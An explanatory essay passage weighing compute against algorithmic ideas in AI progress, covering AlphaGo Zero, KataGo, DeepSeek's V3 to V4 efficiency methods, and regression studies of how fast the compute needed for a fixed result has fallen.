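Crazy Stone might have caught up with AlphaGo given enough search, and the amount needed is a rough measure of AlphaGo's compute-equivalent gain in playing. Doubling the number of search threads added between 89 and 190 points to AlphaGo's rating, and *ELF OpenGo* (2019), a study of a later program from Facebook, puts the gain from doubling the search at about 200. If Crazy Stone gained 100 to 200 points per doubling, it would need between 30 and 800 times as much search to make up its 961-point deficit. The old programs may have improved more slowly than programs with neural networks, in which case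 AlphaGo's gain was larger. This estimate leaves out the compute used to train AlphaGo.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In March 2016 AlphaGo Lee, a version with larger networks, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the next program, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It has one network that outputs move probabilities p and a value v. The network starts with random weights and improves in a loop.

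1. The program plays itself, running 1,600 simulations for each move.
2. For every position, it records the share of simulations that went to each move, π, and the eventual winner, z.
3. Training moves p towards π and v towards z by reducing the loss (z − v)² − Σπ log p, plus a small penalty on large weights.
4. The program plays more games with the improved network.

AlphaGo Zero trained its network to match the results of its own search, because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network alone. If the network gives a move a 10% probability and the search spends 60% of its simulations on it, training raises the 10% towards 60%, and the next search starts from better probabilities. AlphaGo Zero also dropped the rollouts AlphaGo had used and evaluated positions using only the network's value estimates.

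After training for three days on 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. It ran on four TPUs (Google's own chips for neural networks), while AlphaGo Lee used 48. A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games and reached a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee.

AlphaZero then applied almost the same method to chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that it overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training and AlphaGo Lee after eight. The times are short because DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate games, which comes to 4.6 TPU-years over eight hours. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish, though it examined 80,000 chess positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.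 Comparing positions alone overstates AlphaZero's efficiency, since its network does far more arithmetic per position than Stockfish's formula.

### Did self-play replace one input with another?

AlphaGo Zero trained on 29 million games of self-play instead of 160,000 human games. Epoch AI lists it and its immediate predecessor, AlphaGo Master, as the first models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, which is over 250 times the estimate for the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui.

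Nearly all of this compute went into playing games to generate training data. Assuming about 200 moves a game, the program evaluated the network roughly 1.6 trillion times to play its games in the three-day run. It then trained on 1.4 billion positions. Even if training on a position took three times as much compute as evaluating the network once, the games took more than 99% of the total by this estimate.

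But compute did more than replace the missing human games. DeepMind trained the same network on the KGS records, and the self-taught player overtook that version within 24 hours. The human-trained network was still better at predicting human moves, so training on human games seems to have limited how well the program could play.

Network design also mattered a great deal. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same fixed set of self-play games and let each play with five seconds per move, so a slower network searched fewer positions. Residual connections added over 600 Elo points compared with AlphaGo Lee's plain convolutional design, and combining the policy and value networks into one added about another 600.

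### KataGo

ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of AlphaZero, trained on 2,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, which beat ELF OpenGo after training for 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same type, or 1.4 GPU-years. KataGo used about one-fiftieth of the GPU time and no human games. The reduction was about the same when measured in network evaluations.

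David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, ran ablations to find which methods produced the saving. In each, he trained for about two days without one method and estimated how much longer training would take to reach the same strength without it.

| Method | Saving |
|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and who ends up with each point on the board | 1.65 |
| Giving the network averages over the whole board | 1.60 |
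| Supplying facts about Go, such as which stones the opponent can capture | 1.55 |
| Searching thoroughly on only some moves | 1.37 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then removing the wasted tries from the training target | 1.25 |

The fourth method saves compute by shortening most searches. A game gives the value output only one result to learn from, however long the searches are, while the policy output needs careful searches. KataGo therefore searched 600 positions on a quarter of the moves and 100 on the rest, and trained only on the moves with the longer searches. This averages 225 positions per move, so the same compute produces 2.7 times as many games as searching 600 on every move, but a third fewer positions for the policy to learn from.

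The six factors multiply to about 9, which leaves a factor of five or six to explain. Wu suspects that some methods help more in longer runs, and that better engineering explains part of the rest. The ablations also didn't test KataGo's method of starting with a small network and enlarging it in stages. On Wu's cost measure, the first network needed about 1/24 as much compute per position as the last.

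Some of the gains may not carry over to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) takes KataGo as its closest model but cautions that the best way to divide compute may differ in chess, because Go games are long and each gives only one result.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that KataGo's latest network at the time had taken at least 15,881 GPU-days to train, about 31 times as many as the 2019 run.

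### Trading training against search

AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its first choice without any search. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui searched with 176 GPUs and was rated only slightly higher, at 3,144. Heavy training had apparently made up for the lack of search, although the network's design had also improved.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the trade-off between training compute and search compute while keeping the method fixed. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The training took about 500 GPU-hours in total.

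- Ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo points, until the agents played perfectly. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of their games.
- Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.
- Ten times the training compute could replace about 15 times the search compute during play.

By the last rule, an agent trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP that searches 225 positions per move should match one trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP that searches 15, and one trained with 10¹⁷ FLOP that doesn't search at all. The mix that uses the least total compute depends on how many games the agent will play. Jones had expected search to need less compute than training and was surprised that they could replace each other so easily. Jones's explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

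Strength also grew with the logarithm of compute in Connect Four and Pentago, according to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024). *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) applied the fit for those two games to DeepMind's programs and found that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were well below the best strength possible for their training compute. If the same rule holds in Go, networks up to a hundred times larger would have played better after the same training compute. But Go is a much bigger game, so the rule may not hold, and larger networks make search slower.

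### Sutton's reading and the alternative

Sutton credits the success in Go to search and learning, because both scale with compute. The opposing view is that the advance lay in how they were combined. DeepMind's 2016 paper presents AlphaGo this way, as a new search algorithm and a "novel combination" of training methods. The change can be short to describe. The documentation of OpenSpiel, a collection of game-playing software, describes AlphaZero's search as the ordinary kind, except that a value network replaces random rollouts, a policy network replaces equal starting probabilities, and the selection formula is slightly different.

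If compute was the main cause of AlphaGo's strength, older programs like Crazy Stone should have come close to it on a similar machine, but they were almost a thousand Elo points behind. Running AlphaGo on 22 times as many GPUs raised its rating by only 250 points. This suggests that combining search with neural networks mattered more than compute, at least at the scale of 2015.

Accounts differ over whether the new method needs a very large budget. Wu notes that several people have used KataGo's code to train programs from random play to the level of strong or top amateurs in a few days on a single GPU. The best programs before AlphaGo played at about that level. The method therefore did not require DeepMind's thousands of chips, although these people had a fast GPU and several years of improvements to build on.

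The case for compute is stronger above that level. Jones kept the method the same, and ratings rose steadily with the compute budget, without a jump that might suggest a new insight. AlphaGo Zero also supports Sutton's claim that built-in human knowledge eventually stops helping. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same kind of network and search but started from human games and hand-made features. Wu's ablations show that the claim isn't absolute. The two Go-specific methods (predicting ownership and score, and supplying facts about the game) together made KataGo's training about 2.6 times as efficient, even in runs that came close to professional strength.

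## DeepSeek's cheaper training and running of language models

In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company founded in 2023, released V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. It reported that training took 2.788 million GPU hours, worth about $5.6 million at rental prices. Meta had used 30.84 million GPU hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier and did worse on most tests. Many people took the eleven-fold difference as proof that good ideas can replace compute. V3 combined several methods that save arithmetic, memory, or the time chips spend waiting for each other.

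### Mixture of experts

Each layer of a Transformer has two parts. Attention lets a token gather information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In an ordinary, "dense" model, every token uses all the parameters of that network. V3 replaces the network in 58 of its 61 layers with 256 smaller ones, called experts, and one more that all tokens share.

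1. A router gives each of the 256 experts a score for the token.
2. The token goes to the eight experts with the highest scores and to the shared expert.
3. The layer adds up the outputs, weighting those of the eight by their scores.

DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, put the training compute at about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for a dense model with 405 billion parameters.

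The mixture-of-experts method reduces arithmetic but not memory use, because the chips have to hold all the experts. At one byte per parameter, V3 needs at least nine GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. DeepSeek runs its public V3 service on groups of 320 GPUs and acknowledges that such large groups may be a burden for small teams.

Google researchers applied mixture of experts, a decades-old idea, to language models in 2017. DeepSeek divided the network into more and smaller experts and changed how it shares the work among them. If the router sends too much work to a few experts, the GPUs that hold them fall behind and the others wait. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven loads to the training loss, but a strong penalty also makes the model worse.

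V3 instead adds a small number, the bias, to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones by 0.001. For example, an overloaded expert with a score of 0.700 would at first beat an underused one with 0.690 for the last of a token's eight places. After six steps, their adjusted scores would be 0.694 and 0.696, and the token would go to the underused expert. The bias affects only which experts are chosen, and the original scores still set the weights of their outputs.

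In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek tested the bias on a model with 229 billion parameters. It raised the score on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 70.7% to 74.5% but lowered the score on the MMLU knowledge test from 68.3% to 67.2%. The loss fell slightly.

### Latent attention

When a language model writes, it compares the newest token with every earlier one. This requires two lists of numbers for each earlier token: a key, which determines how relevant the token is, and a value, which holds what the token contributes. The software stores these lists in a "KV cache" in memory to avoid recomputing them for every new token. In long conversations, the cache can take up more memory than the chips have available.

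V3's attention has 128 parallel "heads", each with a key and a value of 128 numbers. Storing them all would take 128 × 128 × 2 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in its V2 model in May 2024, stores 576 instead. Of these, 512 are a compressed list from which a matrix multiplication recreates the keys and values, and 64 encode the token's position. At two bytes per number, the stored numbers take up 70 KB per token across V3's 61 layers, compared with 4 MB for the full keys and values.

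Other developers had already reduced the cache by letting several heads share their keys and values. Llama 3.1 405B does this and needs 516 KB per token, so a text of 128,000 tokens takes 66 GB, compared with 9 GB for V3. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) rates latent attention above such sharing in both quality and memory use. Training doesn't need this cache, so latent attention mostly makes the model cheaper to run and explains little of the low training cost.

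### Eight-bit arithmetic and communication

Most large language models before V3 were trained with 16-bit numbers. V3 does most of its matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles their speed. But an 8-bit number in V3's format can have a rounding error of up to about 6%, and a single extreme value can push the ordinary ones out of the format's range. DeepSeek therefore gives every group of 128 values its own scale, so that an extreme value affects only its own group.

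DeepSeek also found that its Nvidia H800 chips keep only about 14 bits when they add up 8-bit products, which caused errors of up to nearly 2% in a test with sums of 4,096 products. To limit these errors, V3's software moves the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. In trial runs of models with about 16 and 230 billion parameters, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers.

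This saving depends on hardware support for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. Nvidia first built this into its data-centre GPUs with the Hopper generation of 2022, which includes the H100 and the H800.

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips to comply with US export rules. Slow links are a particular problem for V3, a mixture-of-experts model, because it spreads the experts of each layer over 64 GPUs and every token has to travel to its experts and back. Without countermeasures, this communication would take about as long as the computation. DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to four machines of eight GPUs, reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data, and arranged the work so that a GPU computes on one batch while it sends another. This eliminates almost all of the waiting.

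### Multi-token prediction

During training, V3 also learns to predict the token after the next one, using one extra Transformer layer. DeepSeek tested this on the 229-billion-parameter model, trained on 540 billion tokens. The HumanEval programming score rose from 44.5% to 53.7%, or about 15 more of its 164 problems, while the MMLU score fell from 67.5% to 66.6% and the loss hardly changed. It is therefore uncertain whether the method improves quality.

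The extra layer's benefit is clearer when the model is running. The layer predicts a second token, and the main model checks it during its next pass. The main model accepts the prediction 85 to 90% of the time, so most passes produce two tokens, and V3 generates text 1.8 times as fast.

### The comparison with Llama 3.1

The table compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 72B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba. All scores come from DeepSeek's own tests of the models before fine-tuning. Total compute is the number of tokens multiplied by the operations per token.

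| | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 72 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 18 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Loss on a text collection, the Pile (bits per byte) | 0.548 | 0.638 | 0.542 |
| MMLU | 87.1% | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 61.6% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
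| HumanEval | 65.2% | 53.0% | 54.9% |

Llama took about 10 times as much compute as V3 and 11 times as many GPU hours. Nearly all of the difference in GPU hours therefore comes from V3's mixture of experts, which does less arithmetic per token. Dividing compute by GPU time gives about 3.9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each of DeepSeek's H800s and 3.4 × 10¹⁴ for each of Meta's H100s, if all of Meta's hours went into the main run. DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic and careful scheduling probably did little more than make up for the H800's slower links and the extra traffic between experts.

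Meta had chosen a dense design because it considered that more reliable for training such a large model. V3 therefore looks especially efficient when compared with Llama. V3 used about half as much compute as Qwen and did better on all the tests in the table.

Qwen, which is dense like Llama, also beat it on MMLU and MATH with less than a fifth of the compute. Part of the newer models' lead on these tests must therefore have another cause, most likely the training data. DeepSeek had raised the share of mathematics and program code in V3's data. On the Pile, Llama had a slightly lower loss than V3, and Qwen had a much higher one. Judged by that loss, V3's compute-equivalent gain over Llama is a little under 10, and its lead in mathematics and programming probably comes partly from the choice of training text.

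### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek multiplied its GPU hours by an assumed rent of $2.

| Stage | GPU hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |

DeepSeek states that the total leaves out earlier research and trial runs. Twelve trial runs published alongside V3 tested the bias, the 8-bit arithmetic and multi-token prediction on models of about 16 and 230 billion parameters. Together they used roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming that none served in two comparisons. That is about a fifth of the computation in the final run, and it excludes failed trials and the development of V2.

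DeepSeek also had a large stock of chips. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs by 2021 for trading and research. In January 2025 the consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper-generation GPUs, and put its total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

These estimates are uncertain, but even a much lower one would be far above $5.6 million. The $5.6 million is roughly what a competitor would pay to rent the chips for V3's final run if it already knew every setting. The estimates cover the equipment to find those settings, train several generations of models and run them for users. Press reports that compared the $5.6 million with American companies' total budgets were therefore comparing the cost of one run with that of a whole laboratory.

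### Was V3 on the existing cost trend?

Dario Amodei, the head of DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, argued in a January 2025 essay that V3's training cost was in line with the existing trend. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year, counting better algorithms, more efficient engineering and faster chips. The leading American models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were seven to ten months older than V3, so he expected a new model of equal quality to cost three to four times less. He judged that V3 was somewhat weaker and allowed another factor of two, which would make a cost eight times lower normal. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, which is roughly four to nine times DeepSeek's figure.

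Amodei's conclusion depends on two guesses, how fast costs fall and how far V3 lagged behind the American models. If costs fall only threefold a year and V3 was as good as those models, the trend would give a saving of about 2.5 times over ten months, much less than V3 achieved. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, objected that Amodei relied on unpublished tests to show that V3 lagged, whereas anyone could download V3 and test it. Amodei also had an interest in the answer, since he was arguing in the same essay for stricter controls on chip exports to China.

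Even if Amodei is right, V3 was not just a product of compute. The cost curve falls partly because developers adopt methods like mixture of experts, so a model on it can owe a great deal to ideas. His argument implies that DeepSeek's rivals were probably making similar savings without publishing them.

### Chips as the constraint

In July 2024 Liang told the Chinese publication 36Kr that the bans on shipping advanced chips were DeepSeek's problem, and that money never had been. Some people cite this remark as evidence that the shortage forced DeepSeek to be inventive, and its work on communication between chips was a response to the slower links of the H800. Others draw the opposite conclusion, that compute still set the limit, because a company that could do so much with its chips would have done more with better ones.

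DeepSeek's later statements favour the second claim. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists too little compute after pretraining as one of three reasons open models were falling further behind the best closed ones.

The hardware of 2020 could probably have trained V3. At 10¹⁴ operations a second each, about a third of their 16-bit peak, High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s would have completed V3's 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training in about 43 days. This estimate ignores the time the chips would spend exchanging data, so the real run might have taken a few months. A100s have no 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, but the mixture of experts and latent attention don't need it. So in 2021 DeepSeek's founder had enough computing capacity for such a run, but he did not yet have the method, and only some of the text that V3 learned from was available.

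### R1 and the allegation of copied data

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek trained it from V3 using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from rewards. The training algorithm was GRPO.

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question.
2. A program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution, and gives it a reward.
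3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward.
4. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely and the others less likely.

GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's own reward. If one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct answer scores +0.75 and each wrong one scores −0.25. Older methods train a second model, usually as large as the first, to predict the reward. GRPO doesn't need this second model, which saves memory and compute.

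In an experiment called R1-Zero, the team applied this method to V3's base model without any worked examples. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to over 70%. For R1 itself, they added examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training.

DeepSeek published R1's training cost in the journal *Nature* in September 2025. Training took 147,000 H800 GPU hours, including 101,000 hours for R1-Zero, and cost $294,000 at $2 an hour. The total is about 5% of the hours used to train V3, the model that the method improved, and does not include V3's own training. Like AlphaGo Zero's self-play, the method uses compute to generate training data, because the model learns from answers it has written.

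An early version of R1 wrote some of the examples used to fine-tune V3. When DeepSeek tested this kind of fine-tuning on an older model, V2.5, the model's score on 500 competition problems rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, but the average answer became twice as long, which made the model more expensive to run.

Soon after R1's release, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid. OpenAI did not publish it. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not learned from copied OpenAI reasoning, but acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data contain many answers written by OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic made a similar accusation, attributing more than 150,000 exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek.

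If the allegations are true, part of DeepSeek's efficiency came from other companies' compute, because training on a model's answers passes on some of what that model learned. The lower arithmetic per token and the smaller cache follow from V3's published design, so they don't depend on whether the allegations are true. DeepSeek's own methods may not fully account for the quality that V3 and R1 reached for their cost.

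### Sparse attention

Latent attention shrinks what the model stores for each token, but the model still compares each token with all earlier ones. In a text of 128,000 tokens, that makes about 8.2 billion comparisons for every head in every layer, and doubling the length quadruples the number. In V3.2, from late 2025, a small component called the indexer scores all earlier tokens, and full attention then compares each token with only the 2,048 that scored highest. This takes at most 262 million comparisons, about 31 times fewer. The indexer still scores every pair of tokens, but each score takes far less computation than a full comparison.

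DeepSeek built V3.2 from an existing model, V3.1-Terminus. It first trained only the indexer, using 2.1 billion tokens, to pick the tokens to which the old attention gave the most weight. Then it trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens, with attention limited to the tokens the indexer picked.

The result is closer to a controlled experiment than anything in the V3 comparison, because sparse attention was the only design change and an experimental version was fine-tuned the same way as its predecessor. The two models performed about equally on standard tests and in user votes, and the new one scored four points higher on one independent test with long texts. Sparse attention made long texts much cheaper to process on the same H800 chips with no measurable loss of quality, though converting the model required training on about 6% as many tokens as V3's pretraining.

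DeepSeek's post-training grew at the same time, from 0.2% of pretraining GPU hours for V3 to more than 10% of pretraining compute for V3.2. Some of the compute that DeepSeek saved elsewhere therefore went into post-training.

### The V4 models

*DeepSeek-V4* describes two kinds of attention that alternate between layers. The first merges every four tokens into a single entry and uses only the most relevant entries, 1,024 of them in the larger model, V4-Pro. The second merges every 128 tokens into an entry and uses all the entries. For a text of a million tokens, the first kind selects from about 250,000 entries, and the second covers all of its roughly 7,800. Both also use the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because recent words usually matter most.

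| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Operations per new token, in a text of a million tokens | 100% | 10% | 27% |
| Size of the KV cache in the same text | 100% | 7% | 10% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge test) | 65.5% | 68.3% | 73.5% |
| SimpleQA Verified (recall of facts) | 28.3% | 30.1% | 55.2% |

The first row of percentages comes from DeepSeek's own estimates. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for running language models, found that V4's writing speed stays almost constant as the text gets longer, although LMSYS had adapted its software to V4 for the purpose.

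V4-Flash beats V3.2 on most tests with about a third of the active parameters, but DeepSeek trained it on 32 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as V3. By the formula C = 6ND, its training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 3.3 × 10²⁴ for V3. DeepSeek therefore used a similar amount of compute to train a smaller model on more text, and the smaller model is much cheaper to run. DeepSeek credits the design, better data and improved training together, and its comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

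V4-Pro fits the input-driven account better, since its training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3's. It also scored nearly twice as high as V4-Flash on factual recall, which suggests that some abilities still depend on size. Even so, DeepSeek judged that V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by three to six months.

Both models store most of their experts' parameters in 4 bits. On existing chips, this saves memory but not time, because the multiplications run no faster than 8-bit ones. DeepSeek expects that future chips could do them a third more efficiently, so part of the benefit depends on new hardware.

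### What case histories can show

A case history can prove that a given amount of hardware was enough for a result. Researchers used eight TPU chips to train a diffusion model that matched the best adversarial networks on small images, and DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3. Others can check such results by repeating the run.

DeepSeek chose its mixture of experts after trials on earlier models, and nobody knows whether a team with a hundredth of the chips would have found the same settings. The chips may also have led researchers to work on the problem, as they probably did with residual connections. Few researchers needed sparse attention before models could read 128,000 tokens.

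Case histories also tend to cover only successes, which can make ideas look more powerful than they are. Suppose twenty groups each test a change that does nothing, and results vary by about one percentage point from run to run. On average, the best of the twenty results will show a gain of almost two points, and the group that got it is the most likely to publish. Chance can't explain AlphaGo's thousand-point lead or the failure of deep plain networks, but it could explain several of the small gains in V3's trials, some of which came with losses on other tests.

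The opposite error is harder to detect. Some good ideas may have looked useless because their inventors could test them only in small runs, so these ideas left no successes to write about. Their absence from the record makes compute look less important than it was. Even a detailed history of a single advance does not show either kind of missing case.

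## How far the compute needed for a fixed result has fallen

Researchers can also choose a result, such as a certain accuracy on ImageNet, and track how much compute models need to reach it over the years. If that amount falls, something other than compute has improved. The estimate can draw on many models, so it depends less on a few famous successes than a case history does.

### AlexNet's accuracy with less compute

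In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI used AlexNet's accuracy as the fixed result. Their copy of AlexNet included the correct label in its top five guesses for 79.1% of ImageNet test images. They compared 15 later image classifiers, training most of them from public code, and counted the operations used to train each one to that accuracy.

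The compute is the number of operations per image, times the number of training images, times the number of passes through them. AlexNet needs 0.77 billion operations per image and 90 passes. EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, needs 0.39 billion and 4 passes. The training images are the same, so the gain is

(0.77 × 90) ÷ (0.39 × 4) ≈ 44.

A 44-fold fall in compute over seven years is about 5.5 halvings, or one every 15.4 months. Hernandez and Brown put the halving time at 16 months. Chips that doubled in efficiency every two years would have improved 11-fold over the same period.

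| Model | Year | Billion operations per image | Passes | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 0.77 | 90 | 1 |
| VGG-11 | 2014 | 7.98 | 12 | 0.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 2.00 | 8 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 3.86 | 8 | 2.2 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 0.14 | 20 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 2019 | 0.39 | 4 | 44 |

By this measure, ResNet-50, a residual network, was a step back from GoogLeNet, even though it finished training at 92.8% accuracy and GoogLeNet at 88.0%. A 50-layer network is too large for a target as low as AlexNet's accuracy, and when Hernandez and Brown shrank it, it became 2.1 times as efficient. Measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed target captures savings on an old result, but little of the value of ideas that make better results possible. Because the target is AlexNet's own accuracy, the 44-fold figure also leaves out whatever AlexNet contributed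 in 2012.

The figure also depends on small choices. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been a factor of 30. Many later models first matched AlexNet when the training program cut the learning rate tenfold. Lowering the rate smoothly instead often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four.

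The pace was similar for a higher accuracy target. Hernandez and Brown calculate that the compute needed to match ResNet-50's accuracy halved every 17 months, falling tenfold by 2019. The compute needed for translation fell faster. The 2017 Transformer needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 network to translate English into French equally well.

### Estimating the trend from many models

Few published models reach exactly the same result, so later studies use regression, which finds the formula that best fits many data points. The formula estimates how much performance improves as compute grows and, separately, how much newer models improve on older ones of the same size. Comparing the two shows how much extra compute would give the same improvement as a year of better methods.

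Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied this to published ImageNet classifiers. They gave every model a score for effective compute,

score = constant + 0.159 × (years since 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute),

and a similar score for data, and fitted both so that together they predicted accuracy. One year adds 0.159 to the score. Multiplying the compute by 2.8 adds the same amount, because 0.154 × ln 2.8 ≈ 0.159. A year of better methods was therefore worth 2.8 times the compute, or a halving about every eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to many random resamples of their data, the average was nine months, with a 95% range of 4 to 25.

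They also used their formula to test how much the choice of target accuracy matters. The halving time was 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60% and less than one month for 88%. Old models can hardly reach 88% with any amount of compute, so almost any new method looks enormously better.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for text. Anson Ho and most of the group worked at Epoch AI. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that developers had tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. Their formula extends a standard scaling law:

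L = (A/N^α) · e^(−a·t) + (B/D^β) · e^(−b·t),

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the publication date in years. The regression sets the other letters. The first term is the error that comes from a model being too small, and the second the error that comes from too little text. Both shrink with the date, so a newer model of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, should have a lower loss.

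The formula gives one halving time for parameters and another for tokens. Compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so the two halving rates add. If the parameters needed for a fixed loss halved every 24 months and the tokens every 12, compute would halve every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8. The estimated halving time for compute was 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

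The best-known estimate from this work is that better methods reduced the compute needed for a fixed result by a factor of 22,000 between 2014 and 2023. Ho's group calls this a naive extrapolation, and small changes in the halving time change it greatly.

| Halving time | Fall in compute over nine years |
|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 17 million |
| 7.5 months | 22,000 |
| 8.4 months | 7,400 |
| 14.3 months | 190 |

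The researchers did not observe even a 10,000-fold fall anywhere in their data. They think this is unsurprising, because few people trained early language models with large amounts of compute, but it means nobody has seen the full gain directly. Gundlach and colleagues later tried to explain this gain with experiments.

### Dividing the credit

A model from 2020 beats one from 2012 because it has better methods, more compute and often more data, and how much each appears to contribute depends on the order in which they are added. Suppose an old model has an accuracy of 60%. More compute alone would raise it to 70%, better methods alone to 68%, and both together to 80%. Compute then adds 10 points if it comes first and 12 if it comes second, while methods add 8 points if they come first and 10 if they come second. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages over both orders and gives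 compute 11 points and methods 9.

Erdil and Besiroglu applied this rule to the accuracies their formula predicted. Better methods accounted for 65% of the progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50, when the training images stayed the same. From ResNet-50 to a large image Transformer of 2020, methods accounted for 35%, compute for 43% and data for 21%. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* summarizes the image results as roughly 45% compute, 45% methods and 10% data.

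By the same rule, Ho's group attributed 5 to 40% of the improvement in language models to better methods, depending on which two models were compared, and the rest to larger models and more text. Methods contributed only about 7% of the progress from an early Transformer to GPT-3. The halving time did not get longer after the Transformer appeared, so the small share probably reflects faster growth in spending on compute rather than slower progress in methods.

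In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso collected records of performance and computing power in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. They found that computing power explains between 49% and 94% of the improvement, and that steady gains took exponential growth in computing power, much as Jones found for the board game Hex.

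"Explains" is used in its statistical sense here, meaning that performance rose in step with computing power. Methods improved over the same decades and may deserve some of the credit. In chess, a comparison by Tom Adamczewski, cited by Erdil and Besiroglu, found hardware about twice as important as software, which gives software about a third of the credit.

### Why the estimates may be biased

The regressions assume that all laboratories have equally good methods on any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this can't be right, and that the error may be large if a laboratory's methods affect how much compute or data it uses.

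Suppose two laboratories publish in the same year and reach the same loss, one using 10²¹ FLOP and better methods, the other using 10²² FLOP. In the data, ten times the compute seems to have made no difference, so the formula underestimates the effect of compute. It then attributes too much of the fall in loss over the years to the date, which makes better methods look more important than they were.

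The bias could also run the other way. Laboratories with large budgets may have the best engineers, in which case the formula counts gains from better methods as gains from compute. Whitfill considers both biases plausible and doesn't claim to know which is stronger. In a simulation that used the dates and data sizes from the 2024 study, a true improvement of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% when better methods tended to be used with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and as 93% when they tended to be used with less (a correlation of −0.5).

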